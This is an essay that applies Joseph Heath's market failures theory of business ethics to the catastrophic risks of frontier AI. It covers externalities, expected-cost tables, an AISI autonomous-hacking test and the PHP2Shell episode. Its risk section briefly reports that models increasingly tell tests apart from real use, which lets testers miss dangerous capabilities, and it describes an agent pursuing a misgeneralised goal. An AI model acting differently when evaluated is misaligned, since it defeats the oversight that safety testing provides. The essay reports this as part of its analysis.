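# The market failures approach to business ethics and the unpriced risk of frontier AI

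## Markets, spillover harms and frontier AI: the background

Business ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what firms and their managers owe to other people. One of its questions is whether a company that breaks no law may profit from an activity that puts the whole public at risk, and pay nothing for imposing that risk. The question arose long ago with chemical works and mines, and it now arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many researchers and several heads of these companies think the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that an AI system, through misuse or loss of control, causes death or damage on a vast scale, up to human extinction.

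One answer to the general question is the market failures approach of the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath, who collected his essays on it in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Heath holds that firms may compete hard for profit but may not profit from market failures, even where the law lets them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of this theory to catastrophic AI risk, so anyone who wants to know what it implies for AI developers has to combine the separate literatures on business ethics and AI safety.

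### What economists mean by a market failure

Heath takes his standard from economics. A state of affairs is Pareto efficient, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose two colleagues bring sandwiches to work, one cheese and one ham, and each would prefer the other's. The arrangement is inefficient until they swap, because swapping would make both better off. The standard is modest. If one colleague had brought both sandwiches and wanted to eat both, that would also be efficient, even though the other would go hungry.

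In the early 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient state when each party pursues only its own interests. Buyers and sellers must know the relevant facts, none can be big enough to set prices, and every cost and benefit must have a price. Much of the moral case for letting firms pursue profit depends on this result, so that case holds only to the extent that markets meet these conditions.

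A market failure occurs when competition does not lead to a Pareto-efficient result. Suppose ten households live on a dark lane, and each would pay up to $50 for a street lamp that costs $200. If they split the cost, each would pay $20 and come out $30 ahead. But the lamp would also shine on households that had not paid, so each waits for the others to pay and no one buys the lamp.

Another kind of market failure, the externality, matters more for AI. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. For example, a dye works might stand upstream of a fishery. Treating its waste would cost the works $100,000 a year, while dumping it in the river would cost the fishery $300,000 a year in lost catch. The works does not pay for the lost catch, so it dumps the waste. This is inefficient, because if the fishery paid the works $200,000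 a year to treat the waste, each would be $100,000 better off. A single fishery might strike that bargain with the works, but ten thousand households downstream probably would not.

A cost of this kind is unpriced because nobody charges the works for it. Internalizing the cost means making the party that causes it bear it. A tax on each barrel of waste could do that, as could a successful lawsuit, an insurance premium that rises with the damage, or a rule that requires treatment. The owner could also internalize the cost voluntarily by paying for treatment. If the works were charged $300,000 a year for dumping, treatment at $100,000 would be cheaper.

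Information asymmetry exists when one party knows facts that matter to another party's decision and the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is about to fail, but the buyer does not and pays the price of a sound car. Buyers who expect sellers to hide defects offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling.

### Profit within the rules, or duties to everyone

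The philosopher Jason Brennan writes in a review of Heath's 2014 book that, before Heath, much of the debate in business ethics was between two theories. The economist Milton Friedman gave the first its slogan in 1970: "The social responsibility of business is to increase its profits" (quoted in Rauterberg's 2016 review of Heath, *The Corporation's Place in Society*). On Friedman's view, managers work for the shareholders, and a manager who spends the firm's money on good causes is spending other people's money without asking them. The manager's duty is to make money within the rules of the game, which include the law and a ban on deception and fraud.

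Stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman made famous in the 1980s, extends managers' obligations beyond shareholders to everyone with a stake in what the firm does, including employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours. Under the theory, managers should balance all these interests fairly, so the dye works would have to weigh the fishery's losses alongside its own returns.

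Heath thinks Friedman's rules are too lax, because the argument for profit depends on all the conditions of an efficient market and the rules protect only a few of them. A ban on fraud deals with some information asymmetries but does not stop the works from polluting the river. Friedman himself argued in his essay that a manager who cuts pollution further than the law or the firm's interest requires is misusing the shareholders' money. On that view, the works should keep dumping if no law forbids it. Heath replies that the dumping brings in profit without the public benefit that was supposed to justify profit.

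Heath objects that managers could not follow stakeholder theory. It gives them too many goals and too many masters, which he compares with the troubles of state-owned companies. There is no agreed way to add up stakeholders' gains and losses, and well-organised groups will get more of a hearing than quiet ones. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath traced part of the trouble to a confusion between two settings. People inside a firm are supposed to cooperate, while firms in the market are supposed to try to beat each other, and many business ethicists had written a single moral code for both. Brennan is blunter and calls both older theories either false or empty, depending on how one reads them, a verdict that few stakeholder theorists would accept. The practical objection still applies strongly to frontier AI, because when a risk falls on everybody, everyone in the world is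 a stakeholder.

### The developers and the dangers

In December 2026 three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Their competitors include the American firms Meta and xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Several of the Chinese firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match the frontier's later jumps.

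The frontier AI market is expensive to enter because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned this series of reports after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of this risk management remains voluntary.

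Two of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues survey could be catastrophic. The more familiar is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to help them do harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to say how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop a novice. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

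The other danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The usual explanation is that developers train a model on examples instead of writing out its instructions, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The mistake was harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a mistaken goal could do serious harm, especially if it had access to computing resources or permission to act in an energy grid or a financial network.

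Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so testers might miss a dangerous capability.

### A measure of capability

Judgements about what AI cannot do soon become outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest test of autonomous hacking so far. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

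Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that each model started on a machine inside the simulation with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its only objective was to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division, and it had to find its own route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In AISI's tests in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an older, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

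The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection software was running on the network, but no human or AI defenders were watching it. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended. However, Zorz notes that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

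AISI concluded that the tests support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The test resembles the second criterion much more than the first.

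The disabled safeguards are probably the most important condition for the ethical question. With the safeguards on, a paying customer should not be able to get this performance from the product, but that depends on a set of filters that the company designs, pays for and may get wrong.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Breaking into one small network is far from a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the rest range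 from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, give estimates about one-tenth as high as those of specialists.

Individual estimates of the risk from AI reach similarly high values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, cites 20% from Bengio and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable, because only some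 have a time limit and they range from extinction to lesser disasters. People who expect the worst are also more likely to volunteer a number.

Specialists also disagree about which AI risks are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, just ahead of the centralization of power. Chatbots can give a misleadingly uniform picture of the danger. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their answers clustered around 10%, which Kauk thinks likely reflects published polls and other human writing.

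Somebody who sincerely answers zero will think that the developers impose no catastrophic risk, so for that person the ethical question does not arise. But even a low probability is enough to raise it. If the chance of losing eight billion lives is 0.5%, a tenth of the survey's median, the expected loss is 40 million lives.

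## Heath's theory: what firms may do to win and what they may not

Competition lets people do things to each other that would be wrong almost anywhere else. A baker who cuts her prices may drive a neighbouring baker out of business, and few people think she has wronged him. It would be a crime to drive him out by burning down his shop. Heath's theory explains why the price cut is acceptable and the arson is not, and it applies the same test to the many tactics in between that no law forbids.

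### Competition is a problem that society leaves unsolved

Heath begins with collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off than necessary. For example, a subway rider who is getting off saves a little trouble by leaving his newspaper on the seat. But if every rider does this, they all have to travel among litter, which they dislike. A rule against littering puts each rider to a little trouble but leaves everyone better off. Heath thinks much of everyday morality consists of rules like this.

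A competition has the same structure, except that the competitors are not supposed to solve the problem. Suppose several runners are racing for a prize. If nobody trains, the most gifted runner will probably win. If a less gifted runner trains for three hours a day, the gifted one has to train too, and then somebody tries four hours. When everyone trains equally, the most gifted runner still wins, but all of them have lost the time they spent training. The runners would be better off agreeing not to train. But spectators enjoy faster races, and Heath thinks this benefit to outsiders is why society encourages runners to compete so hard.

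Firms are in the same position. Suppose two bakeries each sell 1,000 loaves a day at a profit of 20 cents a loaf, making $200 each. If one cuts its price by 5 cents, it sells 1,800 loaves and makes $270, while the other sells 300 and makes $60. So the second bakery cuts its price too. People buy more bread at the lower price, so each bakery now sells 1,200 loaves and makes $180. Together the bakeries make $40 a day less than they did at first, while their customers save at least $100. The bakeries would gain by agreeing to keep prices up, but antitrust law forbids such agreements.

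Competitive prices also show how scarce things are. If the bakeries formed a cartel and kept the price of bread high, bread would look scarcer than it is. Investors would put money into baking when it would do more good elsewhere, and shoppers would switch to substitutes they like less.

Whether a competition benefits the public depends on the tactics competitors use. Heath compares training with taking steroids. Both put pressure on rivals to do the same, but training usually improves an athlete's health, while steroids damage it in the long run. He calls a competition healthy if the benefits to outsiders outweigh the competitors' losses, and unhealthy otherwise. Both kinds of athlete want to win, so their motives do not explain the difference. In Heath's view, rules keep a competition healthy by limiting competitors to the useful tactics.

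### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists can state precise conditions under which market competition leads to an efficient result. Arrow and Debreu proved that any equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient, a result known as the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. In equilibrium, all buyers and sellers are doing as well as they can at the going prices, and supply equals demand. A perfectly competitive market has informed buyers and sellers, none of them big enough to influence prices, and no externalities, because everything people value has an owner and a price. Textbooks often add that competing products are identical, that firms can freely enter and leave the market, and that labour and capital move without friction.

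The proof starts by supposing that some other possible distribution of goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford at the going prices, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their income, because then they could have bought it and spent the rest on making themselves better off still. So the new baskets together cost more than everyone's combined income. But all income comes from what people own and from firms' profits, and firms have already chosen the most profitable production at those prices. The economy therefore cannot produce goods worth as much as the new baskets, so the supposed distribution is impossible.

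This proof assumes that everything Ann cares about is in the basket she pays for. If she lives downstream of the dye works, she also cares about the river. A cleaner river could make her better off with the same basket, so the proof fails at its first step.

The theorem does not prove that market outcomes are fair, since an efficient outcome can still be very unequal. It also does not prove that real markets are efficient, because no real market meets all the conditions. Even a market that meets most of them may be far from efficient. This is the second-best problem, and it gives rise to a major objection to Heath's theory.

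### From the theorem to duties

The philosopher David Gauthier understood morality as a constraint on self-interest, which people need when the pursuit of individual gain leaves everyone worse off than necessary. In *No Need for Morality*, Gauthier (1982) concluded from the theorem that this never happens in a perfect market, so moral constraints have nothing to correct there. He called morality a "Visible Foot" that kicks people into line when Adam Smith's invisible hand fails to guide them.

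Gauthier's argument depends on the absence of externalities. He described a factory owner who pollutes the air without compensating anyone as a parasite, because the owner gains by making other people bear part of the cost. Heath cites Gauthier as someone misled by the idea of the invisible hand, and complains that he failed to emphasise that real markets cannot meet the argument's conditions. This is a little unfair, since Gauthier said plainly that his claim was about an ideal and that externalities exist almost everywhere. They differ more in their interests, since Gauthier asked whether any human interaction could do without morality and Heath asks what managers should do in markets where morality is needed.

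In a 1973 article on social responsibility and economic efficiency, Arrow argued that when the conditions for market efficiency fail, the usual efficiency arguments for maximising profit do not apply, and "it is wrong to obfuscate the issue by invoking them" (quoted by Heath). He singled out externalities and unequal information as cases in which business needs some idea of social responsibility.

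In 1981 the philosopher Christopher McMahon showed how to turn the theorem's conditions into duties. *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* (Moriarty, 2019) explains his reasoning that if the goal is efficiency, and efficiency requires certain conditions, people in the market should not undermine those conditions. Markets need competition, so firms should not fix prices. Markets need informed buyers, so sellers should not lie or use deceptive packaging, and should even correct a buyer's mistaken beliefs about the product. McMahon called these duties "efficiency imperatives". He presented them as the ethics of an ideal market, with only indirect relevance to most real ones. He also thought that everyday morality could sometimes override them, for example by requiring employers to give workers notice of layoffs.

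Heath applies the same reasoning to real firms. Society allows firms to pursue profit, even though this harms their rivals, because competition makes the economy more efficient. This justifies only the ways of making money that contribute to efficiency, so the baker may cut her prices but the dye works may not dump its waste.

Heath developed the argument over several works. In *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (2004), he began with the common belief that the only way to stay ethical in business is to stay out of it, which he traced to the habit of equating profit maximisation with self-interest. His *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006) defined market failure in terms of Pareto efficiency, and the 2007 paper added the comparison with sport. The 2014 book reprinted all three papers alongside later essays, including one on efficiency as the "implicit morality of the market",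 McMahon's phrase.

In that book Heath claims that efficiency imperatives are "pretty much all there is to business ethics", at least for dealings in the market. McMahon would not go so far, but Moriarty considers the two theories fundamentally the same and notes that "pretty much" leaves room for the moral principles McMahon wanted to add.

Heath says firms may compete through "preferred" strategies, which are selling at lower prices, improving products and inventing new ones. Non-preferred strategies include polluting and selling goods with hidden defects. He says the preferred strategies would be the only ways to compete in a perfect market. Moriarty points out that this is not quite right, because perfect competition normally assumes identical products, so firms could not compete on quality. The mistake matters little to the theory, since a better product can benefit the people who choose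 to buy it without harming outsiders.

Managers may aim only at profit rather than the public good, provided that their methods are consistent with the purpose of the market, just as a footballer tries to win rather than to entertain the crowd. The main test is whether a strategy reduces costs or merely moves them onto somebody else. Suppose the dye works finds a process that saves $100,000 a year in materials. It may use the saving to undercut its rivals. It may not fund the same price cut by saving $100,000 on waste treatment and dumping the waste in the river, even though its customers might never notice the difference. Heath thinks managers are usually in the best position to know which kind of saving they have made.

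### Why obeying the law is not enough

Heath thinks the law is too blunt to ban every non-preferred strategy. Enforcing some rules would cost more than the harm they prevent. Some tactics are hard to define in a way that doesn't also cover harmless ones, and in other cases legislators have not acted yet. If the law could ban every such strategy, business ethics would require little more than obeying the law.

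In advertising, for example, a company might label a food "now fat free" although it never contained any fat. The claim is literally true, and a law against every misleading truth would be very hard to write. Heath still considers the label unethical, because it works only by exploiting buyers who do not know that the food was always fat free.

Ethics therefore has to cover harmful strategies that remain legal. To work out what ethics requires, managers should look at the purpose of market regulation. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath says his approach takes guidance from "the policy objectives that underlie the regulatory environment". If environmental law exists to stop firms from passing their costs on to other people, a manager has a reason not to do so even where the law doesn't forbid it.

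An executive might reply that business is a game and everyone knows the rules. Heath draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, whose *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) critically surveys such arguments. Applbaum points out that people often enter a game because they have no good alternative, so expecting rough treatment does not mean they consent to it. You may expect a used-car dealer to lie to you, but that does not entitle the dealer to lie. The executive's reply is even weaker when the victims are not playing at all, like the fishery downstream, which never agreed to compete with the dye works.

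Applbaum concludes that competitive tactics usually do wrong the people they harm, but that the benefits of the whole system may make them permissible all things considered. Heath accepts this with some hesitation, since it means using the losers for other people's benefit. He infers that competition provides only specific exemptions from everyday morality. The baker's exemption covers her price cut because price competition has large public benefits. She would have no such defence if she sold stale bread as fresh.

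### Four rules from sport

Heath models his practical rules on sportsmanship, because parents and coaches have long had to teach children to try hard to win without doing whatever it takes. His 2007 paper contains four main imperatives.

The most important rule is "Do not exploit market failure". Firms must not take advantage of externalities, information asymmetries or market power. The damage from such tactics can spread well beyond the first firm to use them. In 1994, for example, an epidemic of lead poisoning broke out in Hungary shortly after the country privatised its food production. Doctors and scientists eventually traced it to paprika, a staple of Hungarian cooking. Manufacturers had been mixing in ground-up old paint, which often contained lead, to improve the spice's colour. So many did this that officials had all the paprika in the country taken off the shelves and destroyed.

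Heath's explanation combines an information asymmetry with a race to the bottom, in which each firm's harmful step gives its rivals a reason to follow. Shoppers could see the colour of the paprika but not the lead. Honest producers' paprika looked duller, so they came under pressure to add paint too. The case shows how quickly competition can spread a harmful practice when buyers cannot detect it. It does not show that firms have duties beyond the law, because most countries prohibit adding lead paint to food.

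"Do not cheat" means that firms must obey regulations even when breaking them would be profitable. Suppose a new law requires the dye works to treat its waste, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and the fine for dumping is only $50,000. A manager who thinks of the fine as a price will keep dumping. Heath says managers should regard regulations as moral constraints and not just as incentives, so the works must treat its waste however small the fine is.

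"Do not game the rules" forbids tactics that comply with the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, some athletes without asthma take asthma drugs to improve their performance. Officials do not ban the drugs because they cannot easily tell these athletes from those who need the medicine. Heath's business examples include creative accounting and Enron, whose traders exploited loopholes in California's electricity market. The only problem an internal legal review found with one of their strategies was a public-relations risk, since the strategy might have contributed to a declared power emergency.

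"Take the high road" requires firms to follow the other rules even when their rivals do not. An honest firm may lose to those rivals as a result. Heath also suggests a fifth imperative, that firms should not oppose rule changes that would correct a market failure. It has no exact parallel in sport.

### When rivals behave badly

Competition puts managers under pressure that people in many other jobs do not face. If a surgeon performs unnecessary operations, other surgeons have no particular reason to copy him. But if one dye works saves money by dumping its waste and cuts its prices, its rivals have to match those prices or lose customers. A rival that keeps treating its waste may go bankrupt, and the river may end up just as dirty.

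Heath deals with this problem by distinguishing a justification from an excuse. A justification makes an act permissible, while an excuse leaves the act wrong but reduces the blame. Someone who breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire is justified, but someone who breaks it because a gunman threatens him may have only an excuse. In Heath's view, rivals' bad conduct can give a firm an excuse for copying it but never a justification.

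If rivals' dumping justified the factory's own dumping, the fishery would have no complaint against it, and the owner could keep dumping with a clear conscience. If it only excuses the dumping, the factory is still wronging the fishery, and the owner should stop as soon as the factory can afford to. A manager who would otherwise have to close the factory has a better excuse than one who would only miss a bonus, because the pressure is stronger.

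Excuses matter to the theory because it demands so much. Heath acknowledges that competitive pressure would probably prevent any company from following all his imperatives in the near term, and he describes them as an ideal. In Moriarty's example, the duties about information could require a hedge fund manager to tell potential buyers everything she knew about a company's financial health before selling its shares. She would then have trouble making a living from superior research.

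*What's the Point of Efficiency*, a critique of the theory, sharpens this worry. It argues that in imperfect markets the theory demands too much if firms have to achieve efficiency, and too little if they may give up on that goal. Heath's 2007 paper leaves much of this open because he did not try to turn his general imperatives into concrete norms. A firm that breaks one of these imperatives has done something wrong, but how much blame it deserves depends on what else it could have done.

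### What Heath changed in 2023

Heath restated the theory in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). He keeps the basic idea that firms may pursue profit only in ways consistent with the market's purpose of promoting efficiency, but he gives the theory a fuller moral foundation, revises the list of duties and applies them to more people.

The foundation of Heath's theory uses an analogy with war. Philosophers ask both when it is right to go to war and how soldiers should fight once a war has begun. Heath likewise asks both whether a market economy is justified and how people should behave within one. He answers the first question with a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could reasonably agree to. Markets produce large gains from cooperation but distribute them very unequally, and Heath argues that people can accept some inequality in return for the larger gains.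 Pouryousefi (2023), reviewing *Ethics for Capitalists*, objects that Heath provides little evidence of such agreement. Heath could fall back on justifying the rules by their good consequences, but Pouryousefi thinks this would compromise his aim of building a theory in which good ends do not automatically justify the means.

The new list of duties is more moderate. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, report that Heath now gives market actors three permissions. They may follow their own interests in deciding how much to buy or sell, what price to pay or charge, and whether to change their costs of supply, for instance by producing more efficiently. He also gives them four obligations:

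- They should avoid collusion and show restraint when they have market power.
- They should avoid producing negative externalities, or at least minimise them.
- They should not create or exploit information asymmetries.
- They should not make contracts more costly for others, even where the law allows it.

The words "or at least minimise" matter because almost every business harms outsiders in some way, for example through the noise of its delivery vans, and a strict ban would condemn almost all of them. With the softer wording, a firm may be able to defend a harmful activity by showing that it has reduced the harm as far as it can. It is hard to tell from Heath's account how far that is. Mejia and Mass find the new duties more reasonable than the old ones but doubt that a manager without training in economics and philosophy could apply them.

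Heath is also surprisingly lenient about lying. As Mejia and Mass read the book, dishonesty in a sale is permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers stop dealing with each other. They object that a lie wrongs the customer even when the market survives it. McMahon's version was much stricter and included a duty to correct a buyer's mistakes.

### Who has the duties

Heath's earlier work was mainly about professional managers and where their duties come from. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster had argued that a company's conscience is an extension of its owners' consciences, so managers must respect the same everyday moral rules as the people they work for. Heath replied in 2007 that everyday morality is the wrong standard, because managers and investors are both exempt from parts of it in the market. Managers may bargain hard and dismiss unproductive staff, and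 investors may withdraw their money from a failing firm whatever the social consequences. Heath therefore derived the limits on what managers may do from their own role in a competitive economy.

Arguably, the theory should start with the shareholders instead, because a manager's role is defined by working for the owners, and the owners' pursuit of profit is what needs a moral justification. On this view, the ban on exploiting market failures applies directly to shareholders. Managers inherit it as their agents, because people cannot authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. The owner of the dye works may not dump waste in the river, so he cannot give his manager a duty to do it.

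On both accounts, the manager may not dump the waste, but the accounts differ about the shareholders. If the duties belong only to the manager's role, shareholders who press for higher profits may seem to have broken no duty. If the duties begin with the shareholders, they do wrong by demanding the dumping, even if the manager refuses.

*Ethics for Capitalists* makes this dispute less important by applying the theory to everyone in the market. Heath still gives managers a special responsibility for business ethics, but his limits on competition bind both those who give orders and those who carry them out. Within those limits, he argues, something merely permissible for an owner can become obligatory for a manager once the owner delegates it. Owners may pursue less profit than they could, but a manager told to maximise profit must try to do so by every healthy means. The manager must still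 refuse to exploit a market failure, because the owners never had the right to ask for that.

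## Whether catastrophic AI risk is an externality

In his 2007 paper, Heath gives three examples of costs that firms push onto other people: "pollution, congestion, threats to safety". The last seems to cover a product that might kill people who never bought it. Heath objects to all three because a firm that moves part of its costs onto outsiders can charge too low a price, so people buy too much of its product and investors put too much money into making it.

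Writers on AI often call its risks externalities with little argument. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), say developers may spend too little on safety because many of the harms fall on third parties, and that the incentive to spend is weakest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In one of their examples, the price of a model that makes fake intimate images leaves out the harm to the victims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about people whose personal data ends up in a model they never use. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among eight kinds of harm from AI, because private companies collect the gains from frontier development while everybody, including future generations, bears the risk. But they give it only a paragraph, and there are several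 reasons to doubt that catastrophic risk is an externality.

### What a release costs outsiders

A disaster that may never happen can still have a cost today. Economists usually calculate it by multiplying:

expected external cost = added probability of disaster × loss to outsiders

Suppose an AI company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a new model, and the release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people outside the company. Suppose also that each death counts as a loss of $10 million. This means, for instance, that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. It does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum. On these figures, the release causes 10,000 expected deaths, at an expected cost to outsiders of $100 billion.

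The company's own expected loss is much smaller. If it is worth $1 trillion, it can lose at most that much, however many people die, so its expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. It stands to earn $10 billion, so it goes ahead.

The verdict on the release depends heavily on the added probability:

| Added probability | Expected deaths | Expected cost to outsiders | Company's own expected loss |
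|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.001% | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

The company proceeds in every row. At 0.1% this is a terrible decision for everyone else, at least before counting what the public gains from the model. At 0.01% the company's earnings roughly equal the cost to outsiders. At 0.001% the earnings are ten times that cost, so the release may well be worth it.

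Even at 0.001% there is an externality, because outsiders bear a $1 billion cost that nobody charges for, but it is too small to make the release a mistake. An externality can also distort how much a company spends on safety. Suppose a $2 billion testing programme would halve the risk. At 0.1%, the programme would save outsiders $50 billion but save the company only $500 million, so a company that cares only about profit would skip it. At 0.001%, it would save outsiders $500 million, and skipping it is reasonable. Decisions like this probably matter more for Heath's theory than the decision to release at all, since he asks firms, in Mejia and Mass's summary of his 2023 book, to avoid externalities "or at least minimise them".

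The word "added" in the formula is easy to abuse. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Suppose five companies are about to release models that would all give a terrorist the same help. The terrorist needs only one, so each company can say that its own model adds almost nothing, as long as it expects the other four to release theirs. Together the five companies still add the whole risk, so a method of accounting that holds none of them responsible for it is probably flawed.

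### Lost jobs are a different kind of loss

An illustrator who loses a $500 commission because the client used an image generator also loses from a sale she had no part in, but the client saves most of that $500. Economists call her loss a pecuniary externality because it comes only through a change in prices or demand, and somebody else gains roughly what she loses. Heath's theory has to permit losses of this kind, including the baker's loss when a neighbour cuts prices. If an AI disaster kills 10 million people, customers gain nothing comparable to what the victims lose.

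Faivre and Cen make a similar distinction. They write that replacing workers with AI "is not itself an externality" but may have wider effects that are externalities. For example, governments may collect less in payroll taxes just as more people need public support.

Faivre and Cen's treatment of electricity is more questionable. In Ohio, where many data centres have opened, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. They regard rising bills as a strong sign of an externality, but part of the increase may be pecuniary, since the generating company gains what the household loses when demand pushes up the price. But if households have to pay for new power lines that only the data centres need, somebody has moved a cost onto them, which is what Heath objects to.

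### A disaster that never happens

Most releases will not cause a catastrophe. One could argue that if a release kills nobody, it has harmed nobody, so its developer owes outsiders nothing.

Imposing a risk on outsiders can be an externality even if the harm never happens. An insurer charges a family for covering their house even if it never burns down, because the insurer has carried a risk all year. Outsiders carry a similar risk from AI but receive nothing for it. Efficiency also depends on what people would have paid to avoid the risk before they knew the outcome. A drunk driver's neighbours have good reason to want him off the road, even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

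Faivre and Cen add that catastrophic risk harms society even if the catastrophe never happens, because people fear it and act in response. Fear alone is a weak basis for calling the risk an externality, since people can fear a harmless product. Sensible precautions are a better basis, and an emergency in October 2026 shows how outsiders can end up paying for them.

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but could not turn them into an attack, so the bugs went unfixed. Two of the flaws were more than a decade old. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) recounts how, in early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over machines running PHP. A small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks on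 a repair that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif published a video of its own attack by mistake. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes the next day. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could install the fixes safely. *PHP2Shell*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that website operators around the world also took services offline as a precaution. The damage could have been far worse. In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, which he attributed partly to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit.

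Holding OpenAI alone responsible would be too simple, because PHP's maintainers had left old bugs in place and people made the mistakes that turned a planned repair into a rushed one. The leak cannot explain everything either, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempted attacks as early as 17 October. But AI seems to have been a necessary part of what happened. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy as saying that the flaw had been a theoretical worry since 2024 and that nobody could work out an attack until researchers used frontier models.

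The research may also have benefited outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. If criminals with similar models would have found them a few months later, Calif saved website owners from something much worse, and the emergency was costly because capable models exist at all. Either way, website owners had to patch their software whether or not they had ever bought an AI product. The episode supports the fairly narrow claim that more capable models make old software more expensive to defend and that much of this expense falls on outsiders. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Calif did anything wrong. Some of the expense may also have been unnecessary. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

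### When the developers would die too
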